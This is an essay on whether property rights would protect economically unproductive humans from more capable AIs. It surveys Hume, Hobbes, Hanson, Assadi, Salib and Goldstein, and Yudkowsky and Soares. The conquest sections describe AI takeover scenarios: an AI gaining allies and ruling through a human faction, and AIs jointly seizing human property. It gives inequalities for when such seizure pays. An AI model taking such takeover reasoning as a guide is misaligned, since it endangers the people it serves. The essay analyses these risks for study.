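# Do property rights protect the weak from more capable agents? Conquest, AI and the "first they came for the humans" argument

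## The question and where the argument came from

Property rights are the rules by which a society decides who may use a thing, sell it, or keep others away from it. They let a frail pensioner own a house that a stronger neighbour could seize, because the neighbour would then face the police, the courts and the other neighbours. This protection works between people of unequal strength within one country. It is much less clear that it would survive if one group were so much stronger that it could take everything another group owns, with little loss to itself and no police force able to stop it.

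Artificial intelligence raises this old question in a new form. In *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 episode of his podcast on the risks of AI, Daniel Filan describes a world around the year 2100. AIs have worked alongside humans for a few decades, because they were smarter than humans in some ways and dumber in others, and have become part of the human property system. By 2100 they do basically all the work. Humans live off the proceeds of the land and companies they own, and the enormously productive AIs are happy to sell them things. Filan's guest, the essayist Guive Assadi, agreed with this picture and added that humans could own anything except the AIs themselves, including the firms that build AIs and the firms that supply data and computing power. The AIs would earn wages and could hold shares, bonds and land. The question is what would stop the AIs from taking everything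 if they could also defeat humans in any contest of force.

Under present law AIs own nothing, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs are themselves the property of the companies that create them. A shared property system, in which stronger and weaker parties hold assets under the same property and contract law, is therefore still only a proposal for AIs. Assadi would include only AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent from one situation to the next, and he did not think that Claude 4.5 Opus, a leading model when he spoke, qualified.

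### Rights, possession and taking

A property right, in the sense this debate needs, is a claim that others respect and that someone enforces. Respect alone can provide much of the protection. Econlib (2006), an economics website, relays the example of a student who leaves a book bag on a seat in a crowded cafeteria, goes to get lunch, and expects to find both bag and seat on returning. No legislature created this claim. But it is weak, since a stranger who moves the bag risks little more than a quarrel. A claim to a house is stronger because a registry records the owner and a court can send officers to remove an intruder.

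Possession by force can look much like having a right. A large man who takes a cafeteria seat can use it too, but only until he gets up for coffee or a larger man arrives. A right is valuable to weak people because, unlike his hold on the seat, it does not depend on the holder's strength.

There is also a condition between the two, in which the weak keep their possessions because the strong let them. For example, a small boy keeps his sweets as long as his older brother is in a good mood. In *Of Justice*, written in 1751, Hume said that creatures too weak to resist us would hold their possessions by our "permission", and he denied that this amounted to property. The distinction matters for the world of 2100. If AIs do all the work there, they presumably also serve as judges, police officers and soldiers. A human's property right could then become a permission, even if the wording of the title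 deed stayed the same.

Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent or full payment. It is total when the owner keeps nothing, as when thieves empty a flat. It is partial when the owner keeps some of the property. For example, a council might take a strip of someone's front garden to widen a road and pay half of what the strip is worth. Expropriation is selective when it falls on one group and spares the rest, as when older boys at a school take lunch money only from the first-years.

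The version of the question that worries people most involves a taking that is both selective and total. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* gives a human example. The property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all rights, and could easily win a war against them, yet nobody proposes it. Any theory of why property is safe has to explain this restraint and whether the same explanation would apply to humans living among AIs.

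These terms are easy to confuse. For example, "the strong seldom take everything" is a claim about total expropriation, and it could be true even if weak owners regularly lose most of what they have.

### Why the strong might hold back

Most of the answers borrow from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a coordination game, each party does best by following the rule it expects the others to follow. For example, it makes no difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, but a driver who expects everyone else to keep left does best to keep left too. The parties don't need to have promised each other anything. *Self-Interest and Social Order in Classical Liberalism*, an essay on Hume's theory, cites his comparison with two men rowing a boat, each of whom pulls because he expects the other to pull too.

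Coordination games usually have more than one workable rule. A focal point is the rule or boundary that parties settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, with no working phones, may both walk to the big clock only because each thinks the other will think of it. Assadi describes the security of property as a focal point of this kind. But "leave every owner alone" and "leave every AI owner alone" might each be stable once everyone expected it. Game theory alone is not enough to predict which of the two a society of AIs would settle on, or how much they would lose in moving from one to the other.

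In a repeated game, the same parties play again and again, so what someone does today affects how others treat them tomorrow. This can restrain cheating. In an invented example, a café can gain an extra 10 euros by overcharging a regular customer, who will notice and never return. Honest trade earns the café 2 euros of profit a visit, and after each visit the chance of another is nine in ten. The expected number of further visits is then 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or nine, so by cheating the café gives up 18 euros to gain 10. If the chance of another visit is only one in two, the expected number falls to one, and the café gives up only 2 euros to gain 10. In general, honesty is more profitable when v × p ÷ (1 − p) is greater than g, where v is the profit on a visit, p is the chance of another visit and g is the gain from cheating.

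Tourist restaurants have a poor reputation because they have little repeat business to lose by cheating a customer. Similarly, an AI may expect very little from future dealings with humans who no longer produce anything. But cheating even a passing tourist can be a mistake if other customers are watching. If the whole neighbourhood hears about the bill and stays away, the café loses far more than one regular. Much of the dispute about AI is about whether anyone who matters to the AIs would be watching, and whether those observers would see themselves in the victim's place.

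Salib and Goldstein put most weight on a different difficulty, the commitment problem, which arises when both sides would gain from a deal but at least one cannot bind itself to keep its word later. A buyer who must pay in advance worries that the seller will keep the money without delivering, and so may not buy at all, which leaves an honest seller worse off too. Contract law deals with this by letting the buyer sue. That works only if a court can make the seller pay, which is doubtful when the seller is stronger than the court.

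A rentier is someone who lives on income from property rather than work, like a retired couple who live on rent from a flat and dividends from shares. In Filan's scenario every human is a rentier. Taking property is instrumentally rational when it serves the taker's other aims better than leaving it alone would, after counting all the risks and other drawbacks. A thief who steals a car to sell it is weighing these things, perhaps badly, so an alarm or the prospect of prison can deter him. A neighbour who burns the car out of hatred wants the owner to suffer, and the same penalties may not deter him at all.

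Nearly everyone in this debate is arguing about an AI that would steal for gain, rather than one that wants to hurt people. Assadi thinks that even a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world, might decide to work, invest and buy paperclips if revolution looked risky enough. He doubts that anyone could negotiate with an AI that had the aims of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. The distinction also affects which historical cases count as evidence, because a government that robbed a people out of racial hatred, and lost by it, is a poor guide to an AI that feels no such hatred. But the distinction needs some care, because anyone defending a theory can label a conquest that doesn't fit it irrational after the fact.

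### How the debate developed

David Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that the rules of property are a human invention, and in *Of the origin of justice and property* he writes of "the artifice of men". In "Of Justice", part of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he added that justice has no place between parties whose strength is too unequal. He was thinking of animals, colonised peoples and women, and his few paragraphs on the subject are still the starting point for the view that rights follow power.

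The application to machines came much later. At a workshop after the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, some two dozen experts mostly agreed that it was very important to give future robots the right values. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, responded in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a short post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that a law shared with the robots would matter more, even to humans with no skills left to sell.

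In March 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and now forecasts AI progress, asked how a few hundred Spaniards and Portuguese subdued whole regions within a few years. His post for the research group AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, was about whether a small force can seize power, not about property law. He warned that he was no historian and that his cases proved nothing about AI. Others drew what has become the conquest argument from conquests like these. They argue that property rights will not protect humans from more capable AIs, because such rights often failed to protect peoples who met a more advanced society.

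Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, brought the subject into legal scholarship. They posted their article online in 2024, Salib defended it in episode 44 of Filan's podcast, *AXRP*, in 2025, and the *Virginia Law Review* published it in 2026. They propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue, as corporations already can. They argue that trade would then benefit both humans and AIs more than war would.

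Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, approached the question from the opposite side. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would wipe out humanity, and its online supplement answers objections individually. One page, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, contains what may be the sharpest reply to the hope that property rights will protect humans. According to this reply, the exclusion argument, AIs could respect one another's property while denying humans any, without contradiction or loss of trust.

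Assadi published his essay at the end of 2025 and last edited it on 3 January 2026. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI laboratories simulated tasks for training their models, so his employer profits from AI progress. The "first they came for the humans" argument takes its name from Martin Niemöller's lines about those who kept silent while the Nazis came for other people. Assadi argues that AIs that own property will not rob humans, because the precedent would endanger their own property and the economy they rely on. He presents his proposal as close to Salib and Goldstein's, except that it does not need AIs to want human labour. He dropped an early claim that property rights were the best way to prevent a violent AI revolt after a reader objected that he had not compared them with the alternatives.

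Filan, an AI safety researcher by training, interviewed Assadi for two hours in February 2026 and pressed him on most of the weak points in his position. About ninety minutes in, Filan raised the conquest argument, that advanced societies have killed less advanced ones and taken their things, and named Kokotajlo as someone who uses it. Assadi replied that such conquests had rarely ended in genocide or total expropriation.

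The debate has produced four main positions. Hume and those who argue from conquest expect rights to fail once power is very unequal. Hanson and Assadi believe that a shared property system can protect people who produce nothing. Salib and Goldstein think the protection comes from trade and lasts as long as trade with humans is profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs, if they need property rights at all, would keep them for themselves. Much of the disagreement is about facts, or about forecasts that facts could inform. The factual questions include what conquerors did with the property of the people they defeated and whether robbing one group frightens the others. The forecasts include whether AIs would expect newer AIs to overtake them in turn, whether they could limit property rights to AIs and still trust one another, and whether the world gets one dominant AI quickly or many kinds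 over decades.

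## The case that rights fail when power is very unequal

### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume based his view of the weak on a more general claim, that people keep the rules of property only because they are useful. In "Of Justice" he tests the claim by imagining different conditions of life. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would own things, just as nobody in his day owned the air. After a shipwreck, survivors grab whatever will save them without asking whose it was. Hume concludes that in both cases the rules stop being useful, so the duty to follow them ends.

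Hume then imagines a species of rational creatures living among humans who are so weak in body and mind that they cannot resist or, even under the worst provocation, make humans "feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks that the "laws of humanity" would oblige humans to treat them gently, but that humans would owe them no justice and the creatures could own nothing.

Hume thinks property rules bind people only when the rules are useful. A farmer who leaves his neighbour's sheep alone gives up what he could have stolen, but the neighbour leaves the farmer's sheep alone in return. Hume's creatures can't steal a human's sheep or punish a human who steals theirs, so a human who respects their property gets nothing back. The rule is useless to the humans and therefore doesn't bind them. Hume claims that they might still hold back, but only out of "compassion and kindness".

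One step in this argument is doubtful, because a rule might protect people who had no power to demand it. In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), the philosopher Annette Baier points out that children don't make the laws, yet adults' laws give them rights. She thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the rules of the strong might not cover the weak, and the weak can't depend on being covered. This weaker conclusion is compatible with Assadi's expectation that AIs will, for their own reasons, include humans in their property rules, but it is still worrying for anyone who relies on those rules to keep their home.

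Hume applied the idea to three groups. He thought animals were plainly in the creatures' position. He was more careful about American Indians, writing that the superiority of Europeans "tempted us to imagine ourselves" as far above them as humans are above animals. The word "imagine" suggests that he thought the Europeans were wrong. But they still threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity, so kindness did not protect the Indians either. A group can therefore lose its protection just because a stronger group believes it is helpless.

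His third case was women, whom men in many nations had barred from owning property. Baier thinks women were the group Hume mainly had in mind, and the reason he added rough equality to the conditions for justice he had given in his earlier *Treatise*. Hume believed men everywhere had enough force, "when united", to keep women down. Yet he observed that women can usually "break the confederacy" and share in men's rights, which he put down to their charm and powers of persuasion. The explanation is patronising, but men were overwhelmingly strong only as a united group, and many cared more about particular women than about solidarity with other men. Humans facing stronger AIs might likewise be safe if some of the AIs took their side.

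If that failed, the weak would have to rely on the kindness of the strong. Zagorac (2015) finds in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* that this kindness would not protect them enough. On her reading of Hume, people can feel for any suffering creature but mostly help those close to them, and even that help is optional. Hume doesn't specify which of the weak party's interests deserve attention, except that the strong need not protect any that conflict with their own. He also took sympathy to be part of human nature, so he gives no reason to expect it in a machine.

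Powerful agents who mean well can also take the property of the weak. Zagorac describes an example by the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which people on an advanced spaceship find rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The beings could live just as well on another planet, but they refuse to leave. The visitors move them by force, convinced they are doing good. Brian Barry, another philosopher she discusses, noted that humans could be in the position of Hume's creatures if they met a species with advanced technology.

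### Why Hobbes gives a different answer

Thomas Hobbes had started from the opposite premise a century earlier. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that people are roughly equal in the way that matters most, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. Since even the strongest man in a village has to sleep, he has a selfish reason to accept common rules and a ruler who enforces them, and those rules also protect his weaker neighbours.

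Hobbes and Hume reach different answers mainly because Hobbes is describing humans, who risk their lives when they rob each other, and Hume is describing creatures that humans can rob without risk. Hobbes thought that a being with irresistible power would have a right to rule everyone else without their agreement, so he would probably have agreed with much of what Hume wrote about the powerless species. Hume, in turn, could accept that ordinary men can kill each other in their beds.

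A simple inequality shows what is left to argue about. Taking property pays when

G > q × D + C

where G is the value of the property to the taker, D is the damage that the victims would do if they managed to strike back, q is the chance that they manage it, and C is everything else the taker would lose, such as trade with the victims or the trust of third parties. In Hobbes's world D includes the taker's own life and q is never close to zero. For Hume's creatures q is zero, and Hume assumes that C is zero as well, since he writes that "no inconvenience ever results" from using such power. Assadi's argument depends mostly on C being large. The position in this section is strongest if both terms are small for advanced AIs.

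### Three conquests by small forces

In a post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo drew one main lesson from three cases in the early sixteenth century, which is that a group can end up in control without starting with irresistible power. He was answering a common picture of AI takeover, in which an AI that starts in a laboratory with few resources would need almost godlike technology to overcome the rest of the world.

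| Commander | European force | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon at landing | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Ruled the empire about two years after landing in 1519 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers on arrival in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was much bigger | Captured the emperor at their meeting, then took the capital; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
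| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | States around the Indian Ocean, some of which had more cannon | Carried out a plan of 1506 to seize strategic ports by 1513 |

The forces in the table did not defeat much larger armies on their own. Cortés gathered local allies who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage in his own palace, and governed through him for a time. When the city rebelled, the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so roughly 99% of the attackers were native to the region. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed him and gave orders through him. He later murdered the emperor, allied with some of the Inca generals, and ruled through puppets.

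Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to modest advantages in technology, together with experience and diplomacy. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured men still died and gunpowder ran short. He doubts that 500 local warriors with all of Cortés's equipment, and the training to use it, would have conquered Mexico. The invaders also knew more about conquest. Pizarro had Cortés's example, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Their opponents were facing such invaders for the first time and often misjudged what the strangers were willing to do.

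In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A would-be ruler has to become a better focal point than his rivals. He wins a battle, which attracts allies, who help him win a bigger one. In the same way, an AI might advise one human faction against another and gradually become the real ruler of the side that won.

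The conquerors also fought each other. Cortés had sailed illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest. This history counts against the hope that rivalry between AIs will keep humans safe, because stronger parties can fight over who will rule the weak without any of them wanting to leave the weak alone.

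Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had read only encyclopedia articles on the conquests when he wrote the post. He guessed from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro that there had been similar conquests at around the same time, and a quick search then turned up Afonso, whom he had never heard of. This successful prediction is some evidence for his view, but a search for successful conquerors will tend to miss the failures. When asked about failures in the talk, he mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said that attempts on India had probably failed too. The cases show that a small force can sometimes win, but they are weak evidence of how often.

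### The objection from disease

Several readers replied that disease had conquered the Americas. One of them, Matthew Barnett, argued that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed their emperor and most of their other leaders, and led two of the emperor's sons to fight over the throne. According to estimates in the comments on Kokotajlo's post, smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Incas within a few years. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases. Europeans didn't conquer most of it until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had technology no better than the Incas'.

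Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long history books. He also argued that if a force defeated an empire 10,000 times its size after disease had killed nine-tenths of the empire's people, it still beat an opponent 1,000 times its size. Barnett answered that such an empire has lost far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its chain of command has collapsed.

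Barnett seems right to measure strength by organisation as well as numbers, and his answer fits Kokotajlo's own theory. If conquest depends mostly on whom people obey, an epidemic that kills an emperor and his heirs helps the invader by removing the people others obeyed. Kokotajlo's better reply is that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso, whose enemies also had guns. But Afonso wanted ports and did not try to take over whole empires. The record therefore contains two conquests of empires during epidemics and one seizure of ports without an epidemic. These cases show that a modest advantage can be dangerous, especially during a crisis, but not that it is usually enough to take over a large, healthy society.

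The role of local allies is less of an objection, since Kokotajlo thinks recruiting them is part of how takeover works. But it does show that the weak are not necessarily a single group under attack. Most of the people who brought down the Aztec capital were neighbours of the Aztecs with their own grievances, and the Spaniards later broke the treaties they had signed with these allies. Some humans might similarly help an AI because they expected to benefit from its victory.

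### Taking power and taking property

The conquest argument claims that a small but more capable group can take power from a larger one, and that it will then take everyone's property. These claims need separate evidence. Kokotajlo's cases are direct evidence for the first, and Cortés and Pizarro are alarming examples. The cases don't settle the second claim, because he chose them to show who ended up in charge rather than who owned the land afterward.

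A conqueror who can take everything may still prefer to collect taxes, and Pizarro's use of puppet rulers shows that governing through existing authorities can be convenient. But once a conqueror controls the courts and the army, owners keep their land only for as long as he finds it worthwhile, which is close to what Hume meant by holding possessions by permission. How much conquered peoples actually kept is a separate historical question.

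### Legal title against a superintelligence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the same argument more recently in *Dos Capital*, his reply to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel. They had suggested that once AIs and robots replace human labour, the families who invest most wisely could end up owning galaxies. Mowshowitz objected that they had assumed, without saying so, that everyone would go on respecting private property at any scale. He quoted Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human legal title to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and saw no reason to expect ownership to survive changes this large, since historically it certainly had not.

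Yudkowsky is right that a deed has no force of its own. A land registry would not stop a superintelligence that could do everything it wanted without help and feared nobody. But an AI with plans, which may worry about what other AIs will do, could respect a deed because violating it would harm the AI's own interests. The crayon card is therefore a good reply to people who treat property law as a fact of nature, but a weaker reply to Assadi, who tries to explain where that harm would come from.

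Mowshowitz adds a reason to think that q × D in the inequality above would shrink over time. He expects that if all work were automated, the human share of capital would fall towards zero, along with the human share of useful capacity for violence. Human threats would then stop working, and humans would lose control of the state. This would happen just as they came to depend entirely on what they owned.

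### Whether humans could make taking too costly

Filan raised a version of this worry with Assadi. He said that Alaskans own a lot of guns, so the other states would suffer losses if they robbed them, but he doubted that this would protect unproductive humans from far smarter AIs. Assadi replied that groups much weaker than their enemies often do serious damage even when they lose, and that "basically every insurgency is an example of this". He said humans might at least blow up some things that the AIs valued.

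On this reply, Hume's standard is right, but humans would still meet it because they could make their resentment felt. This differs from the main argument in Assadi's essay, where he writes that the security of property does not depend on "the balance of hard power". He told Filan that he had no strong view about the military question.

Filan initially strengthened the reply himself, suggesting that a saboteur can do more harm when the AIs' possessions are more valuable. Suppose humans own a third of all wealth and AIs own the rest. Seizing the human share would leave the AIs poorer only if they lost more than half of their own property in the process. If humans own only 1 percent, the AIs would be poorer after losing slightly more than 1 percent of their property. Humans who had become relatively poor might therefore need to threaten only a little damage to make robbery unprofitable.

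But Filan then countered that AIs might also be far better at security. The two returned to this point when discussing whether weaker AIs could deter stronger ones by threatening to destroy their own data centre. Assadi argued that computers have always been easier to break than land, and that people guard each computer less carefully now than when one machine filled a locked room. Filan answered that Assadi's laptop was not a very important computer, and that owners would spend more on protection if their machines became extremely valuable. They agreed that the question was open.

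Filan's doubt seems the stronger argument for the distant future. Insurgents usually survive by hiding among civilians, which helps when an occupier cannot find them or will not kill everyone nearby. AIs with excellent surveillance and no qualms about killing civilians would not have these limits. Resistance may also fail to stop a conquest even when it inflicts heavy losses. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of their reinforcements, but he could not retake his capital and eventually retreated.

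The power to do harm may also endanger humans, because an AI that fears sabotage has a reason to disarm them first as well as a reason to leave them alone. The threat protects property only if the AIs believe that humans will attack if, and only if, they are robbed. Assadi conceded that his argument would be much weaker if humans were already carrying out a great deal of terrorism against AIs, and he was "not at all optimistic" about what would happen to the humans.

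## The case that a shared property system protects people who produce nothing

Guive Assadi thinks AIs would leave human property alone even if humans could neither hurt them nor do any useful work, because AIs that own things would fear for their own property. Most of his case rests on this argument, and some of its steps have much better support than others.

### From secure property to safe humans

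Assadi starts from the claim that every complex economy needs secure property. He told Filan that ownership settles who may use what, so people can sleep in their own houses instead of looking for an empty one each night. He also said that it rewards effort, because a restaurant owner has much less reason to keep the floors clean if someone might take the restaurant tomorrow. His main historical evidence is the collapse of Russian production after the Bolsheviks seized most private property. He thinks the apparent counterexamples also fit his claim. The Nordic social democratic parties were originally Marxist but gave up on abolishing property before they came to power, and China combines a lot of public ownership with what he calls "comically extreme" capitalism.

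These cases are good evidence that an economy suffers when it robs the people who do its work, but weaker evidence that it has to protect everyone. The Roman Republic, one of Assadi's examples of a society with its own form of property law, treated slaves as part of their owners' estates and still lasted for centuries. An economy run by AIs might similarly need to protect AIs' property but not humans' property.

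Assadi thinks property is secure because it is a focal point. If he is right, owners don't have to like each other, share values, be equally strong or even trade directly for their property to be safe. This matters because AIs may have none of the feelings that help hold human societies together. If respect for property were an instinct, like a taste for sugar, there would be little reason to expect it in AIs.

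His evidence that it isn't an instinct comes from hunter-gatherers, since humans lived that way for most of their history. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who called their economic system "socially enforced altruism". Luck in hunting varies a lot, so it makes sense for a band to share each kill. A skilled hunter who kept his meat for himself and his friends would face ridicule, then ostracism, and sometimes murder. Assadi acknowledges that property customs differ between such groups, but he claims that none of them tolerates inequality or accepts property as much as every large modern society does.

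This supports the modest conclusion that people with much the same instincts can live under very different rules. But it also raises a difficulty for Assadi's argument, because everyone expects and enforces the hunters' rule too, and that rule lets the group take meat from whoever has most. A society can apparently settle on taking people's possessions as firmly as on leaving them alone, depending on which is useful in its conditions. Sympathy and other human feelings may also help sustain modern property law, even if respect for title deeds isn't innate.

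If property is secure only because people expect it to be, a robbery can harm people who lost nothing in it. Every remaining owner has to wonder who will be next. Even an owner who is sure of being spared will find less to buy, because others stop working and investing. Assadi concludes that AIs with wages and savings would have a lot to lose by robbing humans, while an AI with no legal standing has "nothing to lose but its chains". He thinks this would still hold once humans lived entirely on income from what they owned, since the AIs would be protecting the property system rather than the humans' work.

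Assadi adds the condition that AIs must expect to lose more than they gain by switching to another rule, such as one that protects only AIs.

Assadi imagines the AIs reasoning, "first they came for the humans, and I did not speak out". The line alludes to Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who supported Hitler at first and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians with recent Jewish ancestors, including members of his own congregation. He had wrongly assumed that the regime would stop at a certain boundary. Assadi concludes from this history that it is in the interest of people who want to keep their own rights to avoid violating the rights of others.

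Niemöller's story is good evidence that persecution can spread beyond the groups its supporters had in mind. But he learned this too late, so his story is little evidence that supporters will foresee it. The AIs in Assadi's argument would have to be more far-sighted than Niemöller was. Assadi expects them to be, partly because they will know that newer AIs are coming.

He does not regard property rights as a guarantee. He told Filan that if people followed his advice, the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement might be 5 to 10 percent, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He attributed much of the remaining risk to the possibility of a single AI quickly outgrowing the rest of the world.

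### Why the other states leave Alaska alone

Assadi uses Alaska to separate the fear of a bad precedent from other reasons for restraint, since neither the law nor military strength really protects it from the other forty-nine states. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they don't take everything in the state mainly because doing so would destroy trust in property and cause an economic catastrophe.

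Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. Alaska's trillion dollars, divided among about 340 million other Americans, would give each roughly $3,000. American households together own property worth well over $100 trillion. If the seizure reduced the value of their other property by just 1 percent, they would lose more than they gained.

Filan doubted that the same reasoning would protect humans from AIs. Alaskans own guns, but they also produce things, so robbing them would discourage useful work. He also saw "some sort of symmetry" between an Alaskan and himself. If Congress can strip an Alaskan of everything, a Californian like Filan has no obvious reason to feel safe. But an AI that watched humans lose everything could point to a large difference between itself and them, since only the AI works.

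Assadi answered that this difference may not last. An AI that is useful today could later become useless while still owning everything it had saved, leaving it in the same position as the humans. If it had helped to establish that "the useless ones can be liquidated", it would have no protection. He said that such a rule is bad for anyone who plans to retire. This is a reasonable reply, but it departs from the Alaska example, because an AI would have to identify with humans based on a forecast about its own future, whereas Californians identify with Alaskans as they are now. Assadi told Filan that Alaska was a hypothetical case and that he wasn't offering it as evidence.

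In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, had noticed a more general difficulty with such examples. Societies don't conspire to rob the elderly or the left-handed, but most people would refuse to join in even if it were perfectly safe, so such cases don't show whether the restraint comes from law, empathy or wanting to look good. She suggested looking at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression was that these groups do lose property, sometimes under the guise of justice, but are usually treated much better than they would be without law, though she said she hadn't looked into it extensively.

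Courts carry out the wills of the dead, who cannot work, fight or vote. One reason may be that the living want their own wills respected, which is close to Assadi's reasoning. But the dead have living heirs who can sue. Everyone also knows that they will die, while an AI may not be sure that it will become useless.

### What an AI would gain by robbing humans

An invented calculation makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that the AIs join together to take everything humans own, and divide it in proportion to what each AI already has. If humans own a share h of all wealth, each AI's wealth grows by h ÷ (1 − h). An AI comes out ahead only if

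h ÷ (1 − h) > r + t + f

where r is the added chance that it will later lose all its own property because of the precedent, t is the trade it loses, and f is its part of the cost of fighting. Both t and f are fractions of the AI's wealth.

| Share of all wealth that humans own | Gain to each AI, as a share of what it already has |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

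For example, when humans own 10 percent of everything, an AI with property worth $9 million would receive $1 million of the spoils. If it thinks the seizure adds 5 percentage points to its chance of losing everything, its expected loss is $450,000. The seizure is still profitable unless lost trade and fighting cost the AI another $550,000. If humans own only 1 percent, the same AI would gain about $91,000, and its expected loss would still be $450,000.

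A smaller human share therefore makes robbery easier to deter, as it did with the threat of sabotage. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually even without robbing humans, because they will earn higher wages than humans and invest them. On these numbers, slight doubts about its own future would be enough for an AI to leave the last 1 percent alone.

But if r, t and f are all zero, the AIs would still profit by taking even a tenth of a percent. The critics mainly dispute r. Filan suspected that productive AIs could exclude unproductive humans without endangering themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could keep property rights for themselves, which would also make r close to zero. The calculation shows how large r has to be to make taking property unprofitable, but nobody has a good way of measuring r for a society that doesn't exist yet.

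The assumption that all AIs share the spoils also matters. A faction that owned 4 percent of all wealth and took the humans' 1 percent for itself would become a quarter richer, but it would then have to deal with the AIs that owned the other 95 percent. Grace thinks of law roughly as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade a majority, measured by power, to abandon the commitment at the same time, and anyone they approach might report them. Because the organisers need a majority, r could be tiny for the most secure AIs and still protect humans, as long as enough other powerful AIs were worried about becoming victims. Grace's main concern was that a clean dividing line between humans and AIs could make the first robbery look like a special case.

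### Hanson's preference for law over values

Robin Hanson had worked out much of this decades earlier. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he asked what would happen if uploads, which are copies of human brains running on computers, refused to repay their loans and grabbed other people's capital. He compared this to short people killing all the tall people one night. Short people could perhaps do it, but they know that "all the blond people might go next week", and some of their best friends are tall. He noted that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. In a footnote, he extended the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

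In *Prefer Law to Values*, fifteen years later, Hanson asked what kind of robots people should want. Most of his students had told him they wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. He asked his readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place where their skills were valued, good things were cheap and theft was limited. They probably wouldn't look for a nation of sickly people, or study how its inhabitants had answered a survey about their values. Someone choosing a country to retire in would care less about the market for their skills, but just as much about theft.

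Hanson thought that humans living among vastly more capable robots would be like this retiree. They would have few skills to offer, so they would mostly need the robots to be law-abiding enough to respect human property. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves, he expected that humans could afford to live comfortably in the robots' world, though they would not be central to it.

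The analogy leaves out some of the danger. A retiree can visit a country before moving there and can usually leave if it turns out badly, but humanity can't move somewhere else if the robots stop obeying the law. A commenter on Hanson's post also asked why engineers who can build robots that value obedience to the law wouldn't give them other good values too. Hanson's argument is more persuasive if robots obey the law because of what other robots would do to them if they broke it, rather than because an engineer made them obedient.

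Hanson gave such an explanation the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), after readers kept raising the possibility that robots would exterminate humans. He argued that organising the first robbery of a small group takes a lot of effort, so it is worthwhile only if the victims own enough. Once people have organised one robbery, the next is easier, and everyone has more reason to fear being "eaten" in a later round. A group that is well integrated into society will also hear about the plan early, and its members can retaliate against the people who proposed it or suggest a different victim. Assadi published a very similar argument, with similar conditions, sixteen years later. Hanson expected the protection to work only if robots stayed integrated and gained power gradually and peacefully.

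Hanson defended the idea again in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), written for the magazine Quillette. He observed that most working adults could try to kill all the retirees today and take their property. He thinks that fear of punishment and disapproval does more than altruism to stop them, and that the organisers of a first "grabby" revolution should fear becoming the targets of a second one. But he acknowledged that such revolutions have happened.

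Unlike Assadi, Hanson expects AI wages to stay near subsistence, because it is easy to make more AIs. He uses this to argue that setting AIs free would cost their owners little. But an AI that earns barely enough to pay for its own computing has few savings to protect. If most AIs were this poor, Assadi's argument would apply only to the rich minority. A rebel leader could also promise to divide human property equally rather than in proportion to wealth, and the poorest AIs would then gain the most from a revolution.

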